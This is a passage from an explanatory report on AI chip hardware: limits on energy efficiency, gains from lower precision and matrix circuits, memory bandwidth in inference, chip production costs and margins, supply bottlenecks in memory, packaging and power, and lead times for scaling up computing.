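In the late 2060s, Cotra's price curve would pass 5 × 10²² FLOP per dollar, the most that Ho and colleagues' central estimate allows, so this limit has little effect on forecasts for the next few decades. But it rules out the most demanding training runs on today's kind of chip. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year of the world's energy use would power about 10³⁵ FLOP at 16-bit precision. Cotra's highest anchor is 10⁴¹ FLOP, a million times more.

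### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only when a computer erases information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs from its outputs. After copying out the answer, it runs the calculation backwards, which undoes the intermediate results instead of erasing them. In principle, the energy per operation could fall below any of the limits in the table.

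Saving the energy also requires different electronics. An ordinary chip connects each capacitor directly to the full voltage and loses ½CV² as heat. An adiabatic circuit instead raises the voltage gradually. Charging a capacitor over a time t takes a current of CV/t, and a current I through a resistance R produces heat at a rate of I²R, so the total loss is

**(CV/t)² × R × t = CV² × (RC/t)**

Taking twice as long halves the loss. The circuit must also recover the stored energy instead of draining it away, and Ho and colleagues say chips would need a substantial redesign to keep signals synchronized. They left reversible computing out of their model for this reason. Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, is investigating it for CMOS chips. Its *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) describes conventional CMOS as fast approaching its practical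 limits, which sounds more pessimistic than a 200-fold margin.

At current prices, reversible computing would make computation more expensive. Suppose a reversible chip runs at half speed and uses half as much energy per operation. The buyer then needs twice as many chips for the same work. If electricity is 7% of the cost and hardware is the other 93%, the total rises from 100 to 2 × 93 + 3.5 = 189.5. Running at half speed saves money only when electricity accounts for more than two-thirds of the cost, so hardware would have to become far cheaper first.

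## How much can chip design and lower precision add once transistors stop shrinking?

Hardware makes up most of the cost of computing, so forecasters also need to know how much more arithmetic designers can get out of the same number of transistors. Between 2016 and 2025, the number of transistors in Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU rose about 14-fold, while its peak speed rose about 660-fold. Most of the difference came from circuits built to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) and from using fewer bits for each number, but neither can add nearly as much again.

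### From the P100 to the B300

Nvidia's P100 chip (2016) performed 21.2 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its B300 (2025) reaches 2,250 trillion at 16 bits, 4,500 trillion at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits. According to Nvidia's specifications, the P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 mm² of silicon, while the B300 has 208 billion on two dies that together cover about 1,600 mm². These figures are enough to estimate how much of the gain came from lower precision and how much from additional transistors.

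| Source of the gain | Change | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| More silicon | 610 to about 1,600 mm² | 2.6 |
| Denser transistors | 25 to 130 million per mm² | 5.2 |
| More 16-bit speed per transistor | 1,390 to 10,800 FLOP/s | 7.8 |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 2,250 to 4,500 trillion FLOP/s | 2 |
| 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers | 4,500 to 14,000 trillion FLOP/s | 3.1 |
| **Product** | 21.2 to 14,000 trillion FLOP/s | **about 660** |

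Higher clock speeds explain roughly 1.3 of the 7.8, which leaves a factor of 6 for specialised circuits. The last step is more than a doubling because Nvidia gave 4-bit arithmetic extra space on the B300, largely at the expense of the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations use. (Epoch AI's gain of roughly 200-fold for almost the same pair of chips is smaller mainly because it counts bit-operations.)

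Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gives a similar breakdown over a longer period in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024). He compares the K20X of 2012 with the B200 of 2024, which is about 5,000 times as fast. He credits number formats with a factor of 32, complex instructions with 12.5, better transistors with 3, a larger area of silicon with 2, and sparsity with 2. Sparsity helps only if the developer has set two numbers in every group of four to zero.

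A year earlier, NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) had given the same kind of breakdown for the H100, attributing a factor of 16 to number formats and 2.5 to transistors. Dividing the B200's factors by the H100's shows that the B200 gained a factor of 2 from 4-bit numbers, 2 from its second die and only 1.2 from better transistors. The 4-bit gain is available only once, and the second die roughly doubles the cost of the silicon.

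### Why matrix circuits helped so much

Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally estimates that these steps used about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an older manufacturing process, compared with 1.5 picojoules for a 16-bit multiplication and addition. Overhead therefore used about 95% of the energy.

A tensor core spreads that overhead over many operations. Nvidia's first tensor cores multiplied two 4×4 matrices, which takes four multiplications and four additions for each of 16 entries, or 128 FLOP. By Dally's figures, a 16-bit matrix instruction uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic plus the same 30 for overhead. If it does 128 FLOP, that is 1.1 picojoules per FLOP, compared with almost 16 for the single multiplication and addition. This 14-fold saving is close to Dally's factor of 12.5 for complex instructions.

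For the 8-bit version, overhead is down to 16% of the total. Removing all of it would make the chip only 1.2 times as efficient, so this technique can add little more.

Nvidia has since worked on other bottlenecks. The H100's generation added a unit for moving blocks of data between memory and the processor, and the Blackwell generation added a dedicated memory for adding up results (Chen, Shan and Gao, *AWS Challenger*, 2026). In the same paper's comparison, Google's chips and Trainium3, which Amazon designed for machine learning from the start, roughly match Nvidia's GB300 on the cost of generating text, and sometimes beat it. Some of Amazon's advantage comes from paying its suppliers less. If a chip with no graphics heritage only roughly matches a GPU, designers probably can't get another large improvement by starting from scratch.

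Larger packages and faster links are easier to repeat. The two dies in a B200 exchange data at 10 TB/s, slightly faster than the package can read its own memory, so software can treat them as one GPU. Nvidia also links 72 of these GPUs in one rack, where each can exchange data at 1.8 TB/s. Faster links can make each chip more useful, though they don't raise its peak speed.

### How few bits are enough?

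A designer can halve the width of a 16-bit number four times, which leaves a single bit. Nvidia has already used two of those halvings to get down to 4 bits. If speed kept doubling with each halving, going from 4 bits to 1 would raise it by another factor of 4, and the width could not be halved again after that.

Each halving of precision also discards more information. Nvidia's 4-bit floating-point format has one bit for the sign and three for the size, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. To cover a wider range, the chip multiplies each block of 16 numbers by a shared 8-bit scale. The scale adds half a bit per number, for an average of 4.5 bits. A 2-bit format with the same scales would need 2.5 bits per number, so memory use would fall by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.

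Shared scales work badly when one number in a block is far larger than the rest. If the scale maps the largest number to 6, any number less than 1/24 of its size rounds to zero. Training also changes the model's parameters in very small steps, and a step of 0.001 is lost to rounding if the nearest representable values are 0.5 apart. Developers therefore keep a master copy of the parameters at higher precision and use the narrow format only for multiplication.

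With these precautions, training at 8 bits works well. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a 671-billion-parameter model with most of the matrix multiplication at 8 bits. In trial runs on smaller models, the training loss (the model's prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of its value in 16-bit training. DeepSeek kept the more sensitive parts, including attention and the output layer, at higher precision.

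Training at 4 bits is newer, and its results are close to those of 8-bit training but slightly worse. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on 10 trillion tokens. It scored 62.58% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the same model trained at 8 bits, and did slightly worse on coding. Its loss was less than 1% higher than the 8-bit model's for most of the run and about 1.5% higher near the end. In a smaller experiment, another 4-bit format with larger blocks needed 36% more training text, and so 36% more operations, to reach the same loss as NVFP4. The number of 4-bit operations needed to train a model can therefore differ considerably between formats.

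Nvidia also left about 15% of the model's main layers at 16 bits, which limits the speedup. A B300 is 6.2 times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. If 15% of the arithmetic stays at 16 bits, the time falls to 0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 6.2 = 0.29 of the original, so the whole calculation runs only 3.5 times as fast.

In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found more reason for caution about lowering precision. They trained 465 small models at different precisions and concluded that lower precision acts like a reduction in the number of parameters. When they chose model size, data and precision together, about 7 or 8 bits made the best use of a fixed amount of compute. They also found that rounding a finished model to fewer bits does more harm the more data it was trained on. Their largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and better scaling methods may since have lowered the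 best precision.

Running a finished model requires less precision than training one, because there are no small updates to lose to rounding. Companies already run models with 4-bit numbers, and NVIDIA used a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic for its results on a 2026 benchmark of coding agents.

### Fetching takes longer than arithmetic

Faster arithmetic doesn't help if memory can't supply numbers quickly enough. From the P100 to the B300, memory bandwidth rose 11-fold, from about 0.73 to 8 TB/s, while peak arithmetic speed rose 660-fold. Lower precision makes up for some of this gap, since four 4-bit numbers take the same space as one 16-bit number. Even so, the number of operations the chip can do in the time it takes to fetch one number rose from 58 on the P100 to 875 on the B300.

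Generating text shows why this matters. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token it has to use all of its parameters (or, in some designs, a selection of them). Take a model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each, running on an H100 that can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations and read 3 × 10¹² bytes per second, the figures that Dally gives for the chip:

- Arithmetic: 2 × 70 billion = 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which takes 0.07 milliseconds.
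- Fetching: 70 billion bytes, which takes 23 milliseconds.

The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. The usual remedy is to serve many users at once, so that the chip fetches each parameter once and applies it to every request. With about 330 simultaneous requests, the arithmetic would take as long as the fetching.

Long documents and conversations reduce the number of requests a chip can hold at once. The model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. For a model laid out like Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about 0.16 MB per token at 8 bits. Requests in the coding benchmark that NVIDIA describes average about 27,000 tokens, which would take 4.4 GB each. An H100 with 96 GB of memory has only 26 GB left after loading the model, so it can hold five such requests rather than 330.

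Linking chips helps because they can share one copy of the model. The table compares three cases and leaves out the time linked chips spend exchanging data.

| Set-up | Requests per GPU | Fetching per token | Arithmetic per token | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100, one short request | 1 | 23 ms | 0.07 ms | 43 |
| One H100, five requests of 27,000 tokens | 5 | 31 ms | 0.5 ms | 160 |
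| Eight linked H100s, 157 requests of 27,000 tokens | 20 | 32 ms | 2 ms | 620 |

Linking eight chips nearly quadruples the amount of text each chip produces, with no change in its peak speed. Doubling a chip's arithmetic speed while keeping the same memory would barely increase its output in any of the three cases.

Tests on real systems also show large gains outside the arithmetic units. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations force operators to move part of the cache from high-bandwidth memory to ordinary memory or flash storage. TechRadar's *Kioxia says enterprise SSDs can serve as a viable alternative to HBM* describes a demonstration in which flash gave a rack of 72 GPUs 82 times the capacity of its high-bandwidth memory at about 1/320 of the speed.

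Retrieving saved work from slow storage can still be better than repeating it. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on eight B300 GPUs. When the GPUs had only their own memory, 60% of their prompt-reading work was on text they had already processed. Adding shared flash storage raised output 3.7-fold on the same GPUs. WEKA has an interest in this result because it sells such storage, but the test shows that a chip can waste many of its FLOP.

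Training depends much less on memory bandwidth. The whole training text is available from the start, so a chip can apply each parameter it fetches to thousands of tokens. Communication between chips still lowers utilisation, but FLOP are a much better measure of training than of text generation.

### The Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, that measures chips by the work they can do for AI agents. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once, accounting for memory and communication as well as arithmetic. In the modelled workload, each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones.

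By this measure a GB300 is worth about 25 H100s, although Nexithon Technologies points out that its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times the H100's. Links between GPUs explain part of the difference, since the same GPU has 1.9 times as much capacity in a linked group of 72 as in a group of eight. Memory explains another part. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a GB300 is worth eight H200s, so an H200 is worth about three H100s even though the two have the same arithmetic speed.

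Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales to calculate the growth figures given earlier. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips made up about 73% of the agent capacity but half of the computing capacity.

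These totals mostly reflect how many chips companies bought, not gains per dollar. Dividing agent capacity by 8-bit speed cancels out the number of chips, and this ratio rose by a factor of 1.8.

Chip prices allow a rough estimate of the gain per dollar. Epoch AI finds that a GB300 offers 2.3 times as many bit-operations per dollar as an H100, which implies that it costs about 1.6 times as much. With 25 times the agent capacity, it would offer roughly 15 times as much agent capacity per dollar. That figure depends on one modelled workload with very long contexts, which suits the newer chip. It also leaves out the cost of the rest of the rack.

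The index describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half of the predicted output. NVIDIA claims the GB300 can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, a larger gain than the index suggests. NVIDIA's figure is a maximum at one speed target, so Epoch AI's is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

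The jump to Blackwell also looks unusual. Epoch AI expects the next generation, Vera Rubin, to have 2.2 times the agent capacity of the GB300. Nvidia lists Rubin's 4-bit speed as 50,000 trillion operations per second, 3.6 times the B300's. Peak speed may therefore overstate Rubin's improvement for agents, although it greatly understated Blackwell's.

### What is left, and how to count it in FLOP

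Dally expects better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make chips about ten times more energy-efficient, but he gives no date. At the recent pace of 40% a year, that would take about seven years. In 2020, before Nvidia's chips had an 8-bit format suited to training, Cotra expected a somewhat smaller gain, a factor of 6, from deep-learning chips. Dally also expects a further factor of 10 to 100 from more efficient models, but a forecaster who already has a separate multiplier for algorithms would count the same progress twice by including it.

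Dally describes a small test chip that gives an idea of what is possible without smaller transistors. Made on a 5 nm process, it performs 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule when half of its inputs are zeros, about 34 times as many as an H100 performs at 8 bits. But the chip's arithmetic circuits cover only a sixth of a square millimetre, it lacks the large memory a GPU needs, and it reaches that efficiency at its lowest voltage. Its clock speed ranges from 152 to 1,760 MHz. If the lowest voltage goes with the lowest speed, a buyer would need about twelve times as much silicon to do the same work as at the highest speed, which makes little sense while hardware costs far more than electricity.

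For a forecast of training, it is safest to use one precision for the starting price, the growth rate and the amount of computation required. A move to 4 bits then counts as a single gain, and the factor of 3.5 calculated above is worth about four years of progress at 40% a year. The 10³⁰ FLOP training run in the earlier example needed computation 70 times cheaper, and 4-bit training would reduce that to 20 times. A forecaster who extends the 69% annual growth found at each chip's lowest precision assumes that developers will keep halving the number of bits, but they would run out of bits to halve by the late 2030s.

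Even at a fixed precision, the amount of work in a FLOP varies somewhat between chips. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of a FuriosaAI accelerator whose basic operation does more with each piece of data than a GPU's matrix multiplication. These differences matter most for forecasts of how many AI agents the world could run after training one. An estimate that divides the world's total FLOP/s by the FLOP one agent needs assumes that memory and links keep up with arithmetic. For the 70-billion-parameter model handling five long requests on a single H100, that estimate would be about 60 times too high.

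## What does an AI chip cost to make, and how many can be made?

Memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and since 2025 a shortage of it has probably limited production more than anything else. Nvidia spends roughly $6,400 to make a B200 and sells it for five or six times as much, so prices could fall a long way even if chips stopped improving. But buyers want more chips than the industry can make, and while that lasts, production costs have little influence on prices.

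### From a wafer to a finished B200

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates the cost of each part. TSMC makes the B200's two logic dies, which do the arithmetic, on 300 mm wafers that cost an estimated $17,000 each. A wafer has the area of about 88 such dies, but rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle. A standard approximation for a wafer of radius r and dies of area A is

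**dies per wafer ≈ πr²/A − 2πr/√(2A) = 88 − 24 ≈ 65**

That makes each die cost about $260. But a single defect can ruin a die, and larger dies are more likely to have one. Epoch AI assumes a yield (the share of dies that work) of between 40% and 70%. At the average yield of about 57%, a working die costs $460 and a pair costs $920, close to Epoch AI's rounded figure of $900.

The 192 GB of high-bandwidth memory costs about $15 per GB, or $2,900 in all. TSMC then mounts the dies and the memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring, a process it calls CoWoS. When this step fails, both the dies and the memory are lost. If 80% of packages work, Nvidia must buy $3,800 ÷ 0.8 = $4,750 worth of dies and memory for each finished chip, so failures add $950 per chip.

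| Part of a B200 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |

The packaging losses are the least certain item, with a range of $420 to $1,700. A Raymond James analyst estimated a similar total of about $6,000, according to Tom's Hardware.

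At a selling price of $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, Nvidia's gross margin on the chip (the share of the price left after production costs) is around 80%. Its company-wide margin is about 73%. Nvidia sells most of these chips inside servers and racks, and probably earns a lower margin on the other components.

The logic dies account for only 2–3% of a B200's selling price, so even if they cost nothing to make, the chip would be only slightly cheaper unless Nvidia also cut its margin. Memory's share of the production cost is growing. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of component costs across Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 13% for logic.

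### Did transistors stop getting cheaper at 28 nm?

TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* reports that the cost of a transistor fell by 20–30% a year in the chip industry's early decades. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the 3D-chip company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that the decline had ended with the 28 nm process, which entered production in 2011. In Semiconductor Digest, he cites a 2023 presentation by Google's Milind Shah that reached the same conclusion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Shah's figures show that the cost of 100 million logic gates has risen since 2012. Or-Bach has an interest in the claim because his company develops an alternative to shrinking transistors, but Google has no obvious interest in it.

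Wafer prices and transistor counts allow a rough test:

**cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ (wafer area × transistors per unit of area)**

An H100 wafer costs $17,000 and has an area of 70,700 mm², which works out to 24 cents per mm². Each square millimetre holds 98 million transistors, so a billion transistors cost about $2.40. The table shows the same calculation for Nvidia's main data-centre chips since 2012, using transistor counts from Nvidia's specifications. The three oldest wafer prices are estimates from Khan and Mann's *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), and the 3 nm price is from Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

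| Process | Chip | Wafer price | Transistors per mm² | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | K20X (2012) | $2,900 | 13 million | $3.20 |
| 16 nm | P100 (2016) | $4,000 | 25 million | $2.20 |
| 7 nm | A100 (2020) | $9,300 | 66 million | $2.00 |
| 4 nm | H100 (2022) | $17,000 | 98 million | $2.40 |
| 4 nm | B200 (2024) | $17,000 | 130 million | $1.90 |
| 3 nm | Rubin (2026) | $20,000 | 210 million | $1.30 |

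Between the K20X and the B200, the cost fell by about 40% in twelve years, or 4% a year. At the old rate of 20–30% a year, it would have fallen by more than 93%. The decline therefore slowed sharply after 28 nm but didn't stop. The Rubin figure suggests a further drop, but it assumes that Rubin has the same silicon area as Blackwell, and any extra silicon would raise the cost.

Adjusting for yield could remove much of the remaining decline. If 80% of the K20X's dies worked, compared with 57% of the B200's, the cost per billion usable transistors fell only from about $4.00 to $3.30. But Khan and Mann's prices are for 2020, when TSMC had already written off much of its older equipment. A 28 nm wafer probably cost more in 2012, in which case the table understates the decline.

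The next process may well raise the cost per transistor. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* finds that this cost was almost flat for years and is now rising with TSMC's N2 and A16 processes. TSMC says N2 fits about 15% more transistors into the same area than its 3 nm process, so transistors would get cheaper only if an N2 wafer cost less than $23,000. Trade reports put the price at around $30,000, which would make each transistor about 30% more expensive.

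### Factories, machines and research

Wafers have become more expensive partly because factories cost more to build. In 2020, TSMC planned to spend $12 billion on a factory in Arizona that would process 240,000 wafers a year, or $50,000 for each wafer of annual capacity. By 2022, it planned to spend $40 billion on two factories that would process 600,000 wafers a year, or about $67,000 for each wafer of annual capacity, although the second factory would use a more advanced process. Lithography machines account for part of this cost. A standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine costs roughly $200 million, and the newest type costs nearly $400 million.

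If TSMC recovers the $40 billion over five years, construction and equipment add about $13,300 to the cost of each wafer, compared with $6,700 over ten years. Longer product cycles could therefore make wafers much less expensive. They would save only about $350 on a B200's logic dies, however, and savings in memory factories would matter more.

Research costs have grown much faster than the results. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues split progress into two factors:

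**growth rate = research productivity × research effort**

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) measures research effort by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor density grew by a steady 35% a year, while research effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by almost 7% a year, halving about once a decade.

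The same relationship suggests that if research effort stopped growing, density growth would slow, because each gain would still make the next one harder. It would fall from 35% a year to 35% ÷ (1 + 0.068t) after t years, which is 21% after ten years and 15% after twenty. The doubling time would rise from two years to 3.3 and then 4.7. The 18-fold increase may overstate the problem, because some of the research improved chips in ways that density doesn't capture. But imec's roadmap has density doubling only every seven years, which suggests that productivity is now falling faster than it did before 2014.

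### How far could prices fall?

Cotra expected slower progress in chips to cut their purchase price about fourfold, with half of the cut coming from spreading research costs over more chips. Nvidia spends too little on research for spreading the cost to save that much. Its chief executive said that developing the company's current generation of GPUs cost over $10 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Spread over the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips that Epoch AI uses in its cost model, that is about $2,100 per chip, or 6% of a $35,000 price. The share is similar in Nvidia's accounts for fiscal 2025, where research was 10% of revenue.

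Nvidia's margin leaves much more room, as these cases for a $35,000 B200 show. The first two keep Nvidia's profit per chip the same.

| Change | New price | How many times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Design costs spread over three times as many chips | $33,600 | 1.04 |
| Production cost halved | $31,800 | 1.1 |
| Gross margin cut to 50% | $12,800 | 2.7 |
| Margin cut to 50% and production cost halved | $6,400 | 5.5 |

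A fourfold saving is therefore possible, but most of it would have to come from competition. Slower progress might encourage competition by giving rivals time to catch up.

Google's chips show how large the saving could be. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $4,100 for a TPU v6e, which is nearly as fast in 8-bit calculations as a $26,000 H100. Epoch AI also reports that Google and its partner Broadcom have recently started selling TPUs to outside customers, which could lower Nvidia's prices well before chips stop improving. Any saving buyers get this way can't be repeated when progress slows.

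Shrinking margins may already explain much of the recent improvement in price-performance. Raymond James estimates that a B200 costs $6,000 to make and an H100 $3,100. The B200 is 2.25 times as fast at 16 bits, so production cost per FLOP/s fell by only 14%. If a B200 sells for $35,000 and an H100 for $26,000, the price per FLOP/s fell by 40%. The price fell further because the H100 sold for 8.4 times its production cost, while the B200 sells for 5.8 times. This comparison ignores the B200's extra memory and 4-bit circuits, which are worth a lot to some buyers. Even so, a forecaster who extends the recent price trend may be implicitly assuming that Nvidia's margins will keep shrinking.

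### Which parts are in short supply?

Three inputs limit how many AI chips the industry can make: advanced logic wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each goes to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four companies used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. TSMC has expanded that capacity quickly since then, according to industry estimates collected by Epoch AI.

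| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth in the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× |
| 2026 (expected) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4× |

The four companies' share has since fallen to 80–85%. Packaging is still in short supply, but the newsletter Cortex Advisory cites a TrendForce report that the gap between supply and demand should narrow from about 20% to 10% by the end of 2026.

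High-bandwidth memory became the main bottleneck during 2025. Newer chips carry more of it (288 GB on a B300), and the four companies used almost the entire supply in the second half of the year. Buyers spent $35 billion on high-bandwidth memory in 2025. At $15 per GB, that bought about 2.3 billion GB, enough for 12 million B200s or 8 million B300s.

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and all three have effectively sold out. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines. The shortage also affects phones, cars and games consoles, because the same companies make their memory. Micron has said that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so each gigabyte made for AI displaces about three gigabytes of ordinary memory.

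Epoch AI expects the memory bottleneck to last through 2027, while SK Hynix's chief executive expects the shortage to last through 2030. He may be right, but his company sells memory and benefits when customers believe this, because they sign longer contracts at higher prices.

Logic wafers have been less of a constraint so far. The four companies used about 11% of the world's most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, and most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Epoch AI's estimates add up to 3.8 million wafers at 3 to 5 nm in 2025. If TSMC and its rivals had used all of them for dies like the B200's, they would have had enough dies for about 70 million chips, six times as many as the memory supply allowed.

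AI companies can get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, which is quicker than waiting for a new factory, but they can't do this indefinitely. Suppose the total computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year and each wafer yields 40% more computing power every year. The number of wafers AI needs would then grow 1.8-fold a year, and within four years it would equal the number the world produced for all purposes in 2025. Epoch AI expects wafers to become a more serious bottleneck as Nvidia moves to the 3 nm process with Rubin.

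### Is there enough electricity?

By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips with as much 8-bit computing power as 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Those chips would draw over 10 GW at full power. Servers, cooling and other equipment could more than double that. This fits the estimate in Epoch AI's overview that AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand.

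The 40% annual gain in energy efficiency isn't enough to offset the growth in the number and speed of chips. If new computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the electricity needed for new chips grows 1.8-fold a year, or tenfold in four years.

Electricity is more likely to delay data centres than to make them unaffordable. It makes up only about 7% of the cost of computing, so developers can outbid most other users or pay for expensive generators. But large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, according to Epoch AI. Chips stay in warehouses until there is power to run them.

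### How fast is supply growing?

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived and ChatGPT had just set off a rush for chips. Epoch AI's earlier estimate that total computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 includes that surge. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will approach the same rate.

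Most of the growth in computing power comes from higher spending. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $22 billion in early 2024 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, adjusted for inflation, or 76% a year. Total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, so computing power per dollar grew about 42% a year (2.5 ÷ 1.76), although the two trends cover slightly different periods.

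Chip spending can't keep rising 76% a year for long. At that rate, annual spending on chips alone would pass $1 trillion, nearly 1% of world economic output, in about mid-2028. Epoch AI notes that total capital spending on AI, including buildings and power, is already close to $1 trillion a year, and argues that chip production could only speed up further with dramatic changes in the economy.

The growth rate may already be falling. Epoch AI sees some signs of this in 2026, but they aren't statistically significant, and sales may simply have dipped before a new generation of chips. Nvidia hadn't reported any revenue from Rubin, its new generation, by the end of its quarter in July. But the computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Epoch AI attributes this to higher volumes and faster chips.

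### What a 2024 study expected by 2030

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by the end of the decade, given four constraints: electricity, chip production, training data, and the delays that occur when chips exchange data during training. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. Electricity was the tightest constraint. They expected single data-centre campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and thought that a developer could draw on more power by spreading a run over several sites.

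They correctly identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main bottlenecks in chip production. They expected production to grow by 30–100% a year, and estimated that by 2030 a single developer could devote the equivalent of 100 million H100s to one training run. CoWoS packaging capacity grew by around 90% in 2025, near the top of that range, and should grow by around 40% in 2026.

Data centres are also growing at least as fast as the study expected. Epoch AI put the largest one in operation, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 MW in September 2026, close to the bottom of the study's range for 2030. The total stock of AI chips was 15 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and would pass 100 million in early 2028 if it grew 2.5-fold a year. But the study's 100 million was for one developer's training run, and companies now use much of their computing power to run models for customers.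 Supply is consistent with the forecast so far, but the hardest part of the expansion is still to come.

### Why larger projects take longer

Epoch AI argues that growth will slow because each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year of lead time, the delay between planning a project and putting the resulting model to use. A company can rent a few thousand GPUs within days, but it has to build a data centre to use a million, and still larger projects require new power plants and chip factories.

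| Investment in computing | What the company has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent GPUs | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy GPUs | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Pay for major upgrades to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Pay for new chip factories | 4–5 years |

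The lead time rises from nothing at $30 million to about four and a half years at $300 billion. Investors don't know whether a much larger system will pay for itself, so Epoch AI expects them to expand in stages and check the returns before each new stage. Longer lead times slow growth by making investors wait longer between stages.

OpenAI, for example, had over $15 billion worth of computing equipment in 2025, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion in around 2030, but Epoch AI estimates that lead times would delay this until around 2035. If lead time grows by one year with each tenfold increase in scale, each 2.2-fold expansion adds about four months (log₁₀ 2.2 = 0.34 years). Over five rounds of expansion, the extra waits are 0.34, 0.68, 1.03, 1.37 and 1.71 years, which add up to 5.1 years.

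The result depends heavily on the one-year figure. Epoch AI also considers adding only four months for each tenfold increase, which would reduce the total delay to 1.7 years. Some projects have moved far faster than the table suggests. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money, and investors may not wait for results if they are confident enough. Companies have committed enormous sums since 2025, which suggests that many investors are not waiting. However, Meta's 1.5 GW Hyperion project will take four or five years, and a new chip factory takes more than a year to build, however confident investors are.

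The argument is about a company's total computing power. For a year or two, a developer could still increase the size of its largest training runs faster than that total grows by using a bigger share of its chips for training.

### How prices can rise while chips improve

When supply can't respond quickly, the price of computing depends on how much buyers will pay. In 2023, when packaging was scarce, Nvidia's partners sold H100s for $30,000 to $40,000, around ten times what they cost to make. A simple model shows why the production cost hardly mattered. Suppose buyers want D × P^(−ε) units of computing at price P, where ε measures how strongly they respond to price. If the industry can supply only Q units, the price that clears the market is

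**P = (D/Q)^(1/ε)**

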